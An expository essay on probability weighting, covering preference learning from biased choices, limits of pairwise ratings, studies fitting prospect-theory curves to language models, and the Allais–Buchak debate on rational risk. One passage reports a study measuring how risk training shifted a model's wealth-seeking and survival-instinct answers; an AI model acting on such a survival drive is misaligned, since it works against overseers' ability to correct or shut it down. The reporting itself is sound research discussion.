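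A learner can also choose which situations to observe. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) built on the idea of a set of probabilities and selected the situations most likely to reveal the set's unknown edges. This made learning faster and less variable. In Eve's case, observing the coin toss against a sure $78 would help reveal those edges, but another thousand one-prize gambles would add nothing.

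*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how well a learner can identify a weighting rule from noisy choices. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules and updates the probability of each after every choice. In simulations, it could provisionally identify the right rule after about 100 choices, even when the simulated person chose the best option only 60 percent of the time.

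When the true rule was missing from the list, the learner settled on a similar one. For example, when a person cared about the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes, the learner inferred that they cared about the average of the worst 10 percent. In another simulation, the learner became practically certain of a rule that was slightly wrong. So a learner's confidence shows only that one candidate fits better than the others on its list. These substitutes were close to the truth, but if Eve's assistant considered only utility functions, it could become equally confident in x² when she was really weighting chances.

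### Learning mistakes along with rewards

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, models people who may have false beliefs or give in to temptation. If someone walks across town to a café that has closed, the most likely explanation is that they didn't know it had closed, not that they wanted to visit a closed café. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and colleagues estimated preferences and biases together, and showed that a learner that assumes all mistakes are random infers the wrong preferences when people keep making the same mistake.

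Siddharth Reddy and colleagues likewise estimated what people believed about how a system worked. Hong and colleagues report that this made the inferred rewards more accurate. But these methods need a list of possible biases and data that can distinguish each bias from a preference. The person at the closed café provides such data by turning around and going elsewhere. Losing a longshot bet doesn't, because someone who knew the odds would also expect to lose.

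In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from data without specifying them in advance. Their learner started with a planner close to noisy rationality and adjusted it to fit people's behavior across similar tasks. They concluded that learning biases this way is difficult without some prior knowledge of them. Starting near rationality is also one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. A learner that starts by modeling Eve as rational will probably reach utility x² before it reaches a model in which she is making a mistake.

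Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in 2021 that a learner with the right model of a person's irrationality sometimes inferred rewards more accurately than it could from a perfectly rational person. With the wrong model, it could make large errors, so correcting for a bias based on a guess is risky.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning. It points out that methods like those of Evans and Reddy assume that people's behavior stays the same over time. Changes in behavior could help separate tastes from mistakes. If a bettor stops betting on longshots after seeing a few hundred races, the earlier bets probably reflected a false belief. However, the bettor may just have become bored with longshots, and the preference learner would again need an assumption to rule that out.

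### What ratings of AI answers leave out

Developers of AI assistants often learn what people want by showing them two answers to the same question and asking which is better. The standard way to turn these comparisons into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

In the noisily rational model of a choice between two options, the choice probabilities reveal only differences in value, as Rawat and Rust show for models of this type. If raters prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. More ratings would make this estimate more precise but would not show why raters prefer A.

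Suppose a user asks how to invest $1,000. Answer A recommends shares in a start-up that has a 1 percent chance of growing fiftyfold and will otherwise fail, and answer B recommends a savings account. Raters could prefer A for any of the four bettors' reasons for backing the 49/1 horse, or because A is better written. Each of these reasons could produce the same difference of 1 between the scores, and an AI system trained on the scores would learn to recommend start-ups whatever the raters' reason.

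The problem remains even if raters care only about whether an answer is correct, because an answer's score combines how much they value correctness with how likely they think the answer is to be correct. A difference of 1 in A's favor could mean that they value correctness at 10 and think A is 10 percentage points more likely to be right, or that they value it at 2 and think A is 50 points more likely to be right. If the first explanation is right but A is actually 10 points less likely to be correct, the scores should favor the other answer by 1. The Bradley-Terry model can't detect the raters' mistake because it has no separate term for what they believe.

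The total also hides differences between raters. If 73 percent of them always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, the difference in scores is the same as if every rater chose A 73 percent of the time. Like a price in a betting market, the score may not describe any one person's attitude.

Developers could get the missing information by asking raters how likely they think each answer is to be correct, or the recommended investment is to pay off. They could also show the true odds to a random half of the raters. If those raters preferred the start-up less often than the others, false beliefs would explain at least part of its score. If they preferred it just as often, developers still could not assume the score measures what raters want, because people who know the odds can misjudge what a gamble is worth.

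## Do language models weight probabilities as people do?

Engineers first train language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict huge amounts of text, some of it written by people who buy lottery tickets and insurance. They then train the models on examples of good answers, and often on people's ratings of the models' own answers. If a model learned human probability weighting from this material, an assistant built on it could distort the odds even for a user who does not.

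### Fitting a curve to a model

Researchers measure probability weighting in a language model much as they do in a person. They describe two gambles, ask the model to pick one, and repeat the question because the answers vary. They then fit curves to how often the model picked each gamble. The parameter σ sets the curvature of the utility of money, so that winning x dollars is worth x^σ. The parameter γ sets how much Tversky and Kahneman's formula distorts the probabilities, and a value below 1 gives small chances too much weight. Other parameters set how consistently the model picks the gamble with the higher fitted value and, in some studies, how much more losses count than gains. A model that always takes the higher average payoff should have σ = 1 and γ = 1.

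*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) fits models in this way. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) applies a similar method to 20 language models and compares them with 360 Americans. The models and the people chose one gamble from each of the same three pairs.

| Option A | Option B | Higher average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | A |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | A |
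| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | B |

Ge and colleagues put 54 basic questions to each model. They stated the odds in 6 of them. In the other 48, they showed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option and left the model to work out the odds. People answered both kinds of question. Each pair of options also appeared as losses.

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, trained to work through problems step by step, nearly always took the higher average payoff. Their choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect payoff maximizer, while the correlation for conversational models was below 0.5. For people it was only 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to maximize the average payoff. But the conversational models did not choose like people either. The closest of the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of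 0.42 with the human choices.

The next table gives the fitted numbers for people and the leading models. "Fit" is the correlation between the choices the curves predict and the actual choices.

| | σ, stated odds | γ, stated odds | Fit | σ, histories | γ, histories | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| *Reasoning models* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
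| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| *Conversational models* | | | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.57 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 0.55 | 1.53 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

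When the odds were stated, GPT-5.1 chose like a payoff maximizer, who doesn't distort probabilities at all. Even so, it seems to weight probabilities almost exactly as people do, and the curves predict its choices almost perfectly.

### Why the fitted weights mean so little

Three pairs of gambles cannot determine both curves. One pair offers an 80 percent chance of $5,000 or a sure $3,500. Under GPT-5.1's fitted curves, the 80 percent chance gets a weight of 0.737 (γ = 0.81), and $5,000 is worth 1.364 times as much as $3,500 (σ = 0.87). Multiplying the two gives 1.005, so the gamble narrowly beats the sure $3,500. The fitted curves also favor the higher average payoff in the other two pairs, so they predict the same choices as σ = 1 and γ = 1.

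For Olmo 3 7B Think, an open reasoning model, the fit gave the opposite distortion. Its values were σ = 1.33 and γ = 1.16, which means love of risk combined with too little weight on small chances. These curves also assign a higher value to the gamble with the higher average payoff in all three pairs. Ge and colleagues got the same two values for GPT-5.1 using a slightly different formula. Every gamble here pays a single prize or nothing, so this is close to the ambiguity in win bets, where a curved utility of money can offset distorted probabilities.

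The human estimate of γ is no more reliable. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 2.21, and the other formula gives 0.13. Ge and colleagues advise caution about the fitted numbers. The matching γ values in their table therefore can't show that models and people share a weighting function.

Models' actual choices are better evidence. Conversational models often changed their answers when the researchers swapped the order of the options or turned gains into losses, and did so more than people did. No fixed weighting function can produce an order effect, because swapping the options doesn't change their probabilities or payoffs.

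Histories also make γ harder to interpret. A prize with a 10 percent chance fails to appear in 20 draws about 12 percent of the time, and a model that relied on such a history would treat the prize as impossible. A γ fitted to these choices therefore combines any error in estimating the odds with any weighting of them, the same problem as in the insurance data. When given only histories, conversational models shifted away from the option with the higher average payoff, while people shifted toward it.

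### Long odds

None of these gambles has a chance of winning below 10 percent, so they provide little evidence about longshots. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses a question with much longer odds, from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. It offers a choice between a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 and a sure gain of 5, and then a choice between the same chance of losing 5,000 and a sure loss of 5. Most people gamble in the first case and accept the sure loss in the second, which fits overweighting of small chances.

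None of the four main models gave the human pair of answers in 100 attempts. GPT-4 gave the pair that the researchers classed as rational 92 percent of the time, and Llama 3 70B did so 28 percent of the time. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did.

The same models often answered like people on other questions about preferences, so a model can share several human attitudes to risk without weighting probabilities as people do. On six such questions, about matters such as avoiding unknown odds, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five and Claude 3 Opus to four. On ten questions about beliefs, such as whether a coin is "due" to land heads, three of the four models were mostly rational on at least eight.

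Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models. Telling them to think like a rational investor who maximizes expected utility raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by about 4 percentage points. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no further improvement. On the three questions drawn from prospect theory, adding a summary of the theory and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes cut rational answers by about 29 points and raised human-like ones by about 20.

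All twelve models in the study date from 2022 to 2024, before reasoning models became common. Bini and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to preference questions, but newer evidence suggests the opposite for gambles with stated odds. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) fitted a version of Prelec's function to Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reasoned before answering. The fitted curve and the utility of money were both close to straight lines.

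When Tak and colleagues told the model to act afraid, its probability weighting curve bent, and it gave little weight even to high chances of winning. A fitted curve therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and the same model can have a straight curve under a different prompt.

### The newest models and larger prizes

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) reports the most recent tests. It started with 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and scored the 29 that were competent and consistent enough. One set of questions offered a choice between a sure amount and a 25, 50 or 75 percent chance of $10. Many models treated these as math problems and chose the option with the higher average payoff. Their scores varied only about a tenth as much as those of 547 people.

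Fish and colleagues did not fit a weighting function, and their score could miss probability weighting because it averages over the three chances. Someone who overvalued the 25 percent chance and undervalued the 75 percent chance by the same amount would look neutral. The main risk score in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) has the same problem because it averages a model's attitude over a whole set of tasks.

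The models differed more from each other when the prizes were larger. Fish and colleagues asked them for advice on gambles with prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion, including two gambles with a 1 percent chance of winning. On average, the models were indifferent between a gamble and a sure amount about 32 percent below the gamble's average payoff, and all 29 leaned toward caution. In the study's printed examples, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a sure $30,000 over a 1 percent chance of $10 million, which pays $100,000 on average, while Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble.

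That is the opposite of backing longshots, but it doesn't show that these models underweight small chances. With prizes this large, a utility curve that bends downward could produce the same advice. The list of sure amounts for this gamble also stopped at $120,000. Someone with linear utility and Tversky and Kahneman's weighting would value the gamble at about $550,000, so the test could not have measured how strongly a model overweighted the chance.

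### Does an attitude to risk carry over?

Fish and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model's attitude to risk in one setting predicts its attitude in another. Besides the gambles, they gave models and people a standard questionnaire about risky activities such as skydiving. They also collected 508 real dilemmas from people, such as whether to change careers. Models wrote advice on these dilemmas, and both models and people rated pairs of answers, one from a fairly bold model and one from a cautious one.

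Subjects' questionnaire scores predicted which advice they preferred, but their choices in the gambles did not. This held for both people and models, though the scores explained about 28 percent of the variation in models' ratings and under 2 percent of the variation in people's. The scores also predicted how risky the models' own advice was, but not how risky people's advice was. Five newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, roughly followed the same trend.

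The resemblance to people is therefore partial. The 29 models also came from only six companies, and models from one company tend to score alike, so some of the correlation may reflect which company built each model. The failure of the gambles is the more useful result for studying probability weighting, because it suggests that even a well-measured weighting curve from a lottery task might reveal little about how a model would advise someone on a new career.

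Fish and colleagues measured attitudes that the models already had, rather than instilling an attitude in one setting and checking whether it spread. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) comes closer, because researchers trained models toward a chosen attitude and then tested them with written questions on other subjects. Training the open model Gemma 4 31B to seek risk raised its share of risk-seeking answers from 51 to 96 percent. The share of answers matching a wealth-seeking inclination fell from 81 to 27 percent, and the share matching a survival instinct fell from 79 to 27 percent. The same training lowered these shares less in Qwen3.8-27B, to 53 and 57 percent.

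So an instilled attitude to risk can change answers unrelated to gambling. The experiment had no human comparison, so it can't show whether the attitude spreads as it would in a person. It also involved general attitudes to risk, which could spread without changing how the model weights probabilities.

### Imitation, approval or arithmetic

If better data did reveal a human-like weighting curve in some model, researchers would have to ask whether it reflected preference or error, as they do with people. The model might be imitating text by people who overweight small chances, or it might have learned that raters approve of answers that do so. It might also multiply badly and pull its answers toward the middle, as people do when their impressions of numbers are imprecise.

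If imitation were the cause, the curve should already be present after the first stage of training, before engineers train the model on any ratings. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) found a similar result for money when they asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. A version of Llama 3.1 405B trained only to predict text already gave ratings that rose steeply for small sums and then flattened, as people's do. Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary.

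But in two models that Marks and Vollberg studied more closely, the ratings became nearly proportional to the money when the model rated all the sums together. Most of the models they tested also chose the higher average payoff most of the time. This suggests that a model can reproduce the way people talk about money without choosing as they do. Marks and Vollberg could not trace a weighting function, however, because all the gambles were coin tosses.

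Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The best-fitting utility function predicted 70 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's choices before tuning and 94 percent after. The figures for Qwen2.5 7B were 75 and 83 percent. Consistent risk attitudes therefore seem to come largely from instruction tuning. However, a model that has not yet learned to answer questions may answer erratically, whatever patterns it has absorbed from text.

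To test the influence of raters, Ge and colleagues compared Olmo 3 models just before and just after preference training, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. They could do this because the developers publish intermediate versions. In the conversational 7B model, γ rose from 0.80 to 0.81, and the other fitted numbers barely changed. In the reasoning version, γ rose from 1.13 to 1.16. They found no systematic effect of preference training, and they suspect that earlier training on examples of good answers caused most of the difference between the conversational and reasoning versions.

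This is the most direct evidence against raters as the source, but it is weak because a real change in weighting might not show up in the three pairs of gambles. The comparisons used in training may also have included few risky choices. Bini and colleagues conjecture that learning from human feedback made the larger models in their study more human-like, but they did not test this. A stronger experiment would train copies of one model on ratings that differ only in how much the raters favor longshots, then test each copy on gambles with several prizes and chances from 0.1 to 99 percent.

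Poor arithmetic is easier to check. Researchers could state the average payoff of each gamble, or use Oprea's method and replace the gamble with a sure payment that requires the same calculation. If the curve disappeared when the average was stated but persisted with the sure payment, arithmetic would be the likely cause. Ge and colleagues compared pairs of related models and found that training in mathematics brings models closer to the average payoff. But such training may also teach a model to treat any question about a gamble as an exercise with one right answer. Fish and colleagues' results suggest that this happens, since models that maximized the average payoff for a $10 prize became cautious when the prize was $1,000 or more.

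A single human-like answer cannot show which of these causes produced it. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) therefore starts with the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite average payoff that people will pay only a modest price to play. It then tests whether models that name a similar price also respond as people do when the rules change slightly. A model that had only memorized the famous answer might fail on these variations.

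### Prospect theory as a training method

Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) in 2024, a preference training method named after the two psychologists who developed prospect theory. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, while other methods need people to compare two answers.

KTO starts from r, the logarithm of how much more likely the model in training is to give an answer than the original model was. It compares r with a reference point z, the average of r over the answers that the model now gives. The value of a good answer is

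λ_D × s(β(r − z)),

and the value of a bad answer is

λ_U × s(β(z − r)),

where s is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model to raise the total value, which makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

The method borrows three features of prospect theory's treatment of outcomes. It measures gains and losses from a reference point. Its value curve flattens as gains or losses grow. With β and λ_D set to 1, for example, raising r − z from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the value of a good answer, and raising it from 1 to 2 adds 0.15. The separate multipliers λ_D and λ_U let engineers make bad answers count for more than good ones, as losses count for more than gains for people.

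KTO leaves out the probability weighting function. The gains and losses in its formula are changes in how likely the model is to produce a given text, and the formula doesn't include the odds of a bet or an investment. If raters label advice to back longshots as good, KTO will train a model to give that advice, but so will any other method that uses the same labels.

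## Can it be rational to weight probabilities nonlinearly?

Ben knows the odds on his 49/1 horse. If he would still back it after thinking the bet over, his weighting of chances is a preference, but it could still be unreasonable. The debate over whether such preferences are reasonable began in the early 1950s with two choices between large prizes.

### The Allais choices

In May 1952, during a lunch break at a conference in Paris, the economist Maurice Allais put two hypothetical choices to the statistician Leonard Savage (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020, *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*). Savage had come to present a set of axioms that imply expected utility, and his answers violated one of them. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives the choices with prizes in dollars, one between Gambles 1 and 2 and the other between Gambles 3 and 4.

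- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- Gamble 3: an 11 percent chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose Gambles 1 and 4, as Savage did. They do not want to risk a certain fortune, but when they will probably win nothing, they accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower in exchange for a much larger prize.

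No utility function fits both answers. Let the utility of nothing be 0, the utility of $500,000 be a, and the utility of $2,500,000 be b. Preferring Gamble 1 requires a > 0.10b + 0.89a, which simplifies to 0.11a > 0.10b. Preferring Gamble 4 requires 0.10b > 0.11a, which contradicts the first inequality for any values of a and b.

### Savage's second thoughts

Savage later decided that he had made a mistake in choosing Gamble 4. He imagined drawing one of 100 tickets, with these prizes.

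| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If Savage draws a ticket from 12 to 100, his choice makes no difference in either pair, so he needs to consider only tickets 1 to 11. For those tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the $500,000, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched to Gamble 3. He compared his error to that of a man who adds a $93.85 radio to a $2,134.56 car because the difference seems trifling, although he would not pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

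Savage did not expect this to convince everyone. He wrote that anyone who keeps the conflicting preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle behind his reasoning, and in experiments some people do keep them. Dietrich and colleagues also point out that an outsider cannot tell which preference to correct just by noticing a conflict. For example, someone who preferred the ten chances in eleven would have kept Gamble 4 and given up Gamble 1.

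Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. According to *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019), he wanted to show that a rational person may depart from expected utility, not that real people do, which almost everyone at the conference accepted. He argued that a prudent person can sensibly value certainty, and that the chances in a gamble can complement one another, so the value of an 11 percent chance of $500,000 can depend on whether the other 89 percent also brings $500,000. He required only that rational people rank their options consistently, use objective probabilities where they exist, and never choose a gamble that is plainly worse than another, and these requirements do not imply expected utility.

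Suppes (1959), in *Review of Maurice Allais, Critique des Postulats et Axiomes de l'École Américaine*, objected that Allais's examples depend on special psychological considerations, and that accepting them would weaken the theory of rationality. But a weaker theory is an improvement if the stronger one forbids reasonable choices. The objection therefore assumes that the stronger theory forbids no reasonable choices, which Allais denied.

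Another reply, made by O. Hagen in 1972, is that the stated probabilities do not determine which tickets win. If tickets 91 to 100 carry Gamble 4's big prize, the two choices no longer match on tickets 1 to 11. Mongin calls Savage's argument specious for this reason, but I think that goes too far. A person who cares only about prizes and their probabilities should not mind which ten tickets win, and so should accept a conclusion that is sound for at least one numbering. The real disagreement is over whether Savage was entitled to ignore tickets 12 to 100.

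### From four premises to expected utility

The independence axiom generalizes Savage's move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists it as one of the four premises from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory derives expected utility.

- Completeness: given any two gambles, a person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
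- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B if and only if a chance p of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance of B, and otherwise C.

Allais's prizes show how the derivation works. Continuity implies that $500,000 is as good as some chance of $2,500,000 with nothing otherwise. Suppose that for one person this chance is 92 percent. Independence lets the person replace $500,000 with that chance wherever it appears. Gamble 2 then becomes a 91.9 percent chance of $2,500,000 (0.10 + 0.89 × 0.92), slightly worse than Gamble 1's 92 percent. Gamble 3 becomes a 10.1 percent chance (0.11 × 0.92), slightly better than Gamble 4's 10 percent.

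Independence also implies that a larger chance of the better prize is better, and completeness and transitivity turn these comparisons into a single ranking. The 0.92 is this person's utility for $500,000, on a scale where $2,500,000 has a utility of 1, and the sums are expected utilities. The same steps work with any number of prizes. If the person's utility for $500,000 were below 10/11 (about 0.91), they would prefer Gambles 2 and 4. Nobody who satisfies all four premises strictly prefers both Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

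The substitution also requires that the person treat a chance of a chance as a single overall chance, which Mongin lists as a separate assumption. Exacta prices suggest that racetrack bettors don't combine chances this way.

The economist Paul Samuelson defended independence at the Paris conference. He argued that if C happens, the person gets C either way, so C should not affect the choice between A and B. Allais answered that Samuelson was reasoning as if the draw had already taken place. Before the draw, the person might still get C, and that possibility may affect how much risk they want to take with the rest.

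Some defenders of expected utility accept the common answers and describe the outcomes in more detail. They treat winning nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 as worse than simply winning nothing, because it brings regret. This removes the contradiction, but it might also empty the theory of content, since a sufficiently inventive description could make any choices consistent.

### Risk as a third element of choice

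The philosopher Lara Buchak gives up independence. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, she proposed risk-weighted expected utility, which Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarizes. Rank the possible outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The value of an option is

u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better. The risk function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. Otherwise r works like the weighting function in rank-dependent models, but Buchak treats it as part of rational choice.

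Her example is a choice between a stable job, with a utility of 4, and a job at a start-up.

| Start-up's result | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 20% | 1 |
| Moderately successful | 50% | 4 |
| Very successful | 29% | 6 |
| Amazingly successful | 1% | 7 |

The start-up guarantees a utility of 1. It adds an 80 percent chance of 3 more, a 30 percent chance of another 2, and a 1 percent chance of another 1. Its expected utility is therefore 1 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.01 = 4.01, just above the stable job. For a cautious person with r(p) = p², it is worth

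1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10.

It is worth 4.88 to a person with r(p) = √p, whom Buchak calls risk-inclined. All three people agree on how good and how likely each result is, yet the cautious one takes the stable job.

Buchak concludes that beliefs and desires do not settle what to do, because a person must also decide how much a benefit should count when they would get it in only some of the possible cases. They can count it in exact proportion to its probability, but in her view rationality does not require this.

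The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss for two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but will not risk a guaranteed cup unless the possible gain is very valuable. Expected utility theory can explain these preferences only by assuming that both people value a second cup less than the first, which is false of the second person.

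Buchak's theory also allows the common choices in the Allais paradox. Suppose that r(p) = p², $500,000 has a utility of 0.5, and $2,500,000 has a utility of 1. Then Gamble 1 is worth 0.500 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.495, while Gamble 3 is worth 0.006 and Gamble 4 is worth 0.010.

### From caution to longshots

The formula allows risk-seeking as readily as caution. If money has linear utility, Ben will back his horse whenever r(0.01) is above 0.02, because a winning $1 ticket pays $50. With r(p) = √p, the ticket would be worth $5 to him. Buchak describes such a person as caring more about what happens in the better cases. According to Suppes, Allais similarly held that people who like risk will prefer the more spread-out of two gambles with the same average.

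The persuasive examples, however, are mostly about caution. Clark's *Allais Paradox* discusses a man who prefers a virtual certainty of £2 million to a one-in-a-billion chance of a quintillion pounds, although the longshot pays a billion pounds on average. Allais asked who could call such a man irrational. It is harder to sympathize with someone who makes the opposite choice. One reason is that a bad result can ruin a person, while missing a jackpot rarely does. But ruin is an outcome, so its badness belongs in the utility function, as does the urgent need that makes $50 so valuable to Ana. Once we set such needs aside, I see no principled reason to allow extra weight on the worst cases but forbid it on the best.

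The usual weighting curve is a harder case than √p because it overweights both extremes. The same person overpays both for a small chance of a prize and to remove a small chance of a loss. Buchak's conditions on r permit this, and a person could want both a secure minimum and something to hope for. But imprecise impressions of numbers would produce the same curve, so someone with this curve has more reason than Buchak's cautious person to check whether it reflects a taste.

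The curve, too, produces the Allais answers only for some utilities. With Prelec's function at an α of 0.65, a person chooses Gambles 1 and 4 only if $500,000 has between about 79 and 95 percent of the utility of $2,500,000.

### Splitting a prize in two

Some forms of weighting are much harder to defend because they can lead a person to choose a dominated gamble. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each prize level and a better chance of reaching at least one. Even Allais thought a rational person would never choose a dominated gamble.

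Weighting each chance separately breaks this rule. In the earlier example, one ticket offered a 2 percent chance of $1,000, and a worse one offered a 1 percent chance of $1,000 and a 1 percent chance of $999. With linear utility and Prelec's function at an α of 0.65, a person who weights chances this way would pay more than $40 to exchange the better ticket for the worse one.

Buchak's formula avoids this because it is rank-dependent, so the two chances together get only the weight of a 2 percent chance.

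Without rank dependence, a theory avoids the problem for every possible split only if the weight of a chance equals the sum of the weights of its parts, which makes every weight equal its probability. Kahneman and Tversky instead assumed in their original theory that people notice dominated options and discard them before weighing anything. According to Bernheim and Sprenger, most economists have found this unsatisfying because it adds an assumption to the theory without changing the weights that cause the problem.

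Nonlinear weighting can therefore be rational if the weights depend on how outcomes rank. This argument may not apply to the people in Bernheim and Sprenger's experiments, whose weights did not seem to change with rank.

### Plans that do not last

Suppose Ben has linear utility, weights overall chances by the same Prelec function, and enters a two-step draw. He has a 10 percent chance of passing the first step. If he passes, he can stop with $250 or continue for a 10 percent chance of $1,000.

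Before the draw, a plan to stop gives him a 10 percent chance of $250, which is worth $45 to him. A plan to continue gives him a 1 percent chance of $1,000, which is worth $67, so he plans to continue. But if he passes the first step, the remaining 10 percent chance of $1,000 is worth only $179, and he takes the $250.

A dealer could exploit this. Ben starts with a ticket that pays $250 if he passes the first step, and pays $20 to exchange it for one that continues to the $1,000 draw. If he fails the first step, he is $20 worse off than if he had kept the original ticket. If he passes, he pays another $20 to change back and is $40 worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond that people who depart from expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or base their choices on something besides consequences.

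Ben can avoid the loss by predicting his own behavior. If he knows that he will stop at $250, he will not pay for the exchange. But then he would pay up to $22 more for a ticket that did not let him stop, since that ticket is worth $67 to him and one with the option to stop is worth $45. An expected utility maximizer would never pay to lose an option. Nor would he pay to avoid information, because, as Savage observed, a person is free to ignore it. Savage allowed one kind of exception, a patient who would rather not know that an illness is fatal. The knowledge itself harms the patient, whereas Ben's only difficulty is that he would act on what he learned.

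Ben could also stick to his plan. Mongin reports that the economist Mark Machina rejected the planning principles the argument depends on. In Machina's view, Ben need not ignore the risk he has already taken. He wanted a 1 percent chance of $1,000, and passing the first step is part of that chance. The drawback is that Ben will turn down $250 for a 10 percent chance of $1,000, while someone with identical tastes who faced the same choice without the earlier risk would take the $250.

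Weighting each step separately, as racetrack bettors seem to do with exactas, also makes the plan stable. Continuing is then worth 0.179 × 0.179 × $1,000, or $32, so Ben plans to stop and does. But the way a ticket is described now affects its value to him. He would sell the right to continue to the end for $40, then buy it back for $60 if someone described it as a single 1 percent chance of $1,000.

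Buchak argues that the threat of sure loss does not show that only expected utility is rational. I think she is right about a person who foresees the problem or keeps to a plan, but each solution has a drawback that a person who maximizes expected utility does not face.

### The long run

The oldest defense of judging bets by their average payoff is that, over many bets, the actual payoff per bet tends to approach that average. Ben loses 50 cents on average each time he bets a dollar on a 49/1 horse with a 1 percent chance of winning. Over 1,000 such bets, his expected total loss is $500, and his chance of being ahead is less than 0.2 percent.

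With Prelec's function at an α of 0.65, a single one-dollar bet looks worth $3.37 to Ben. But if he applied the same function to the total result of 1,000 bets, he would value the series at a loss of roughly $500, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over that many bets. So someone who backs a longshot every week and judges each bet in isolation is accepting bets that they would refuse as a package.

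The argument has little force when the choice will not be repeated. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two bets that each gain 4.5 on average. One is a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 5.5 million and otherwise loses 1. A person who took the second bet 1,000 times would have a 99.9 percent chance of losing every time. The longer the odds, the less likely a person's average result over a lifetime is to be close to the expected value.

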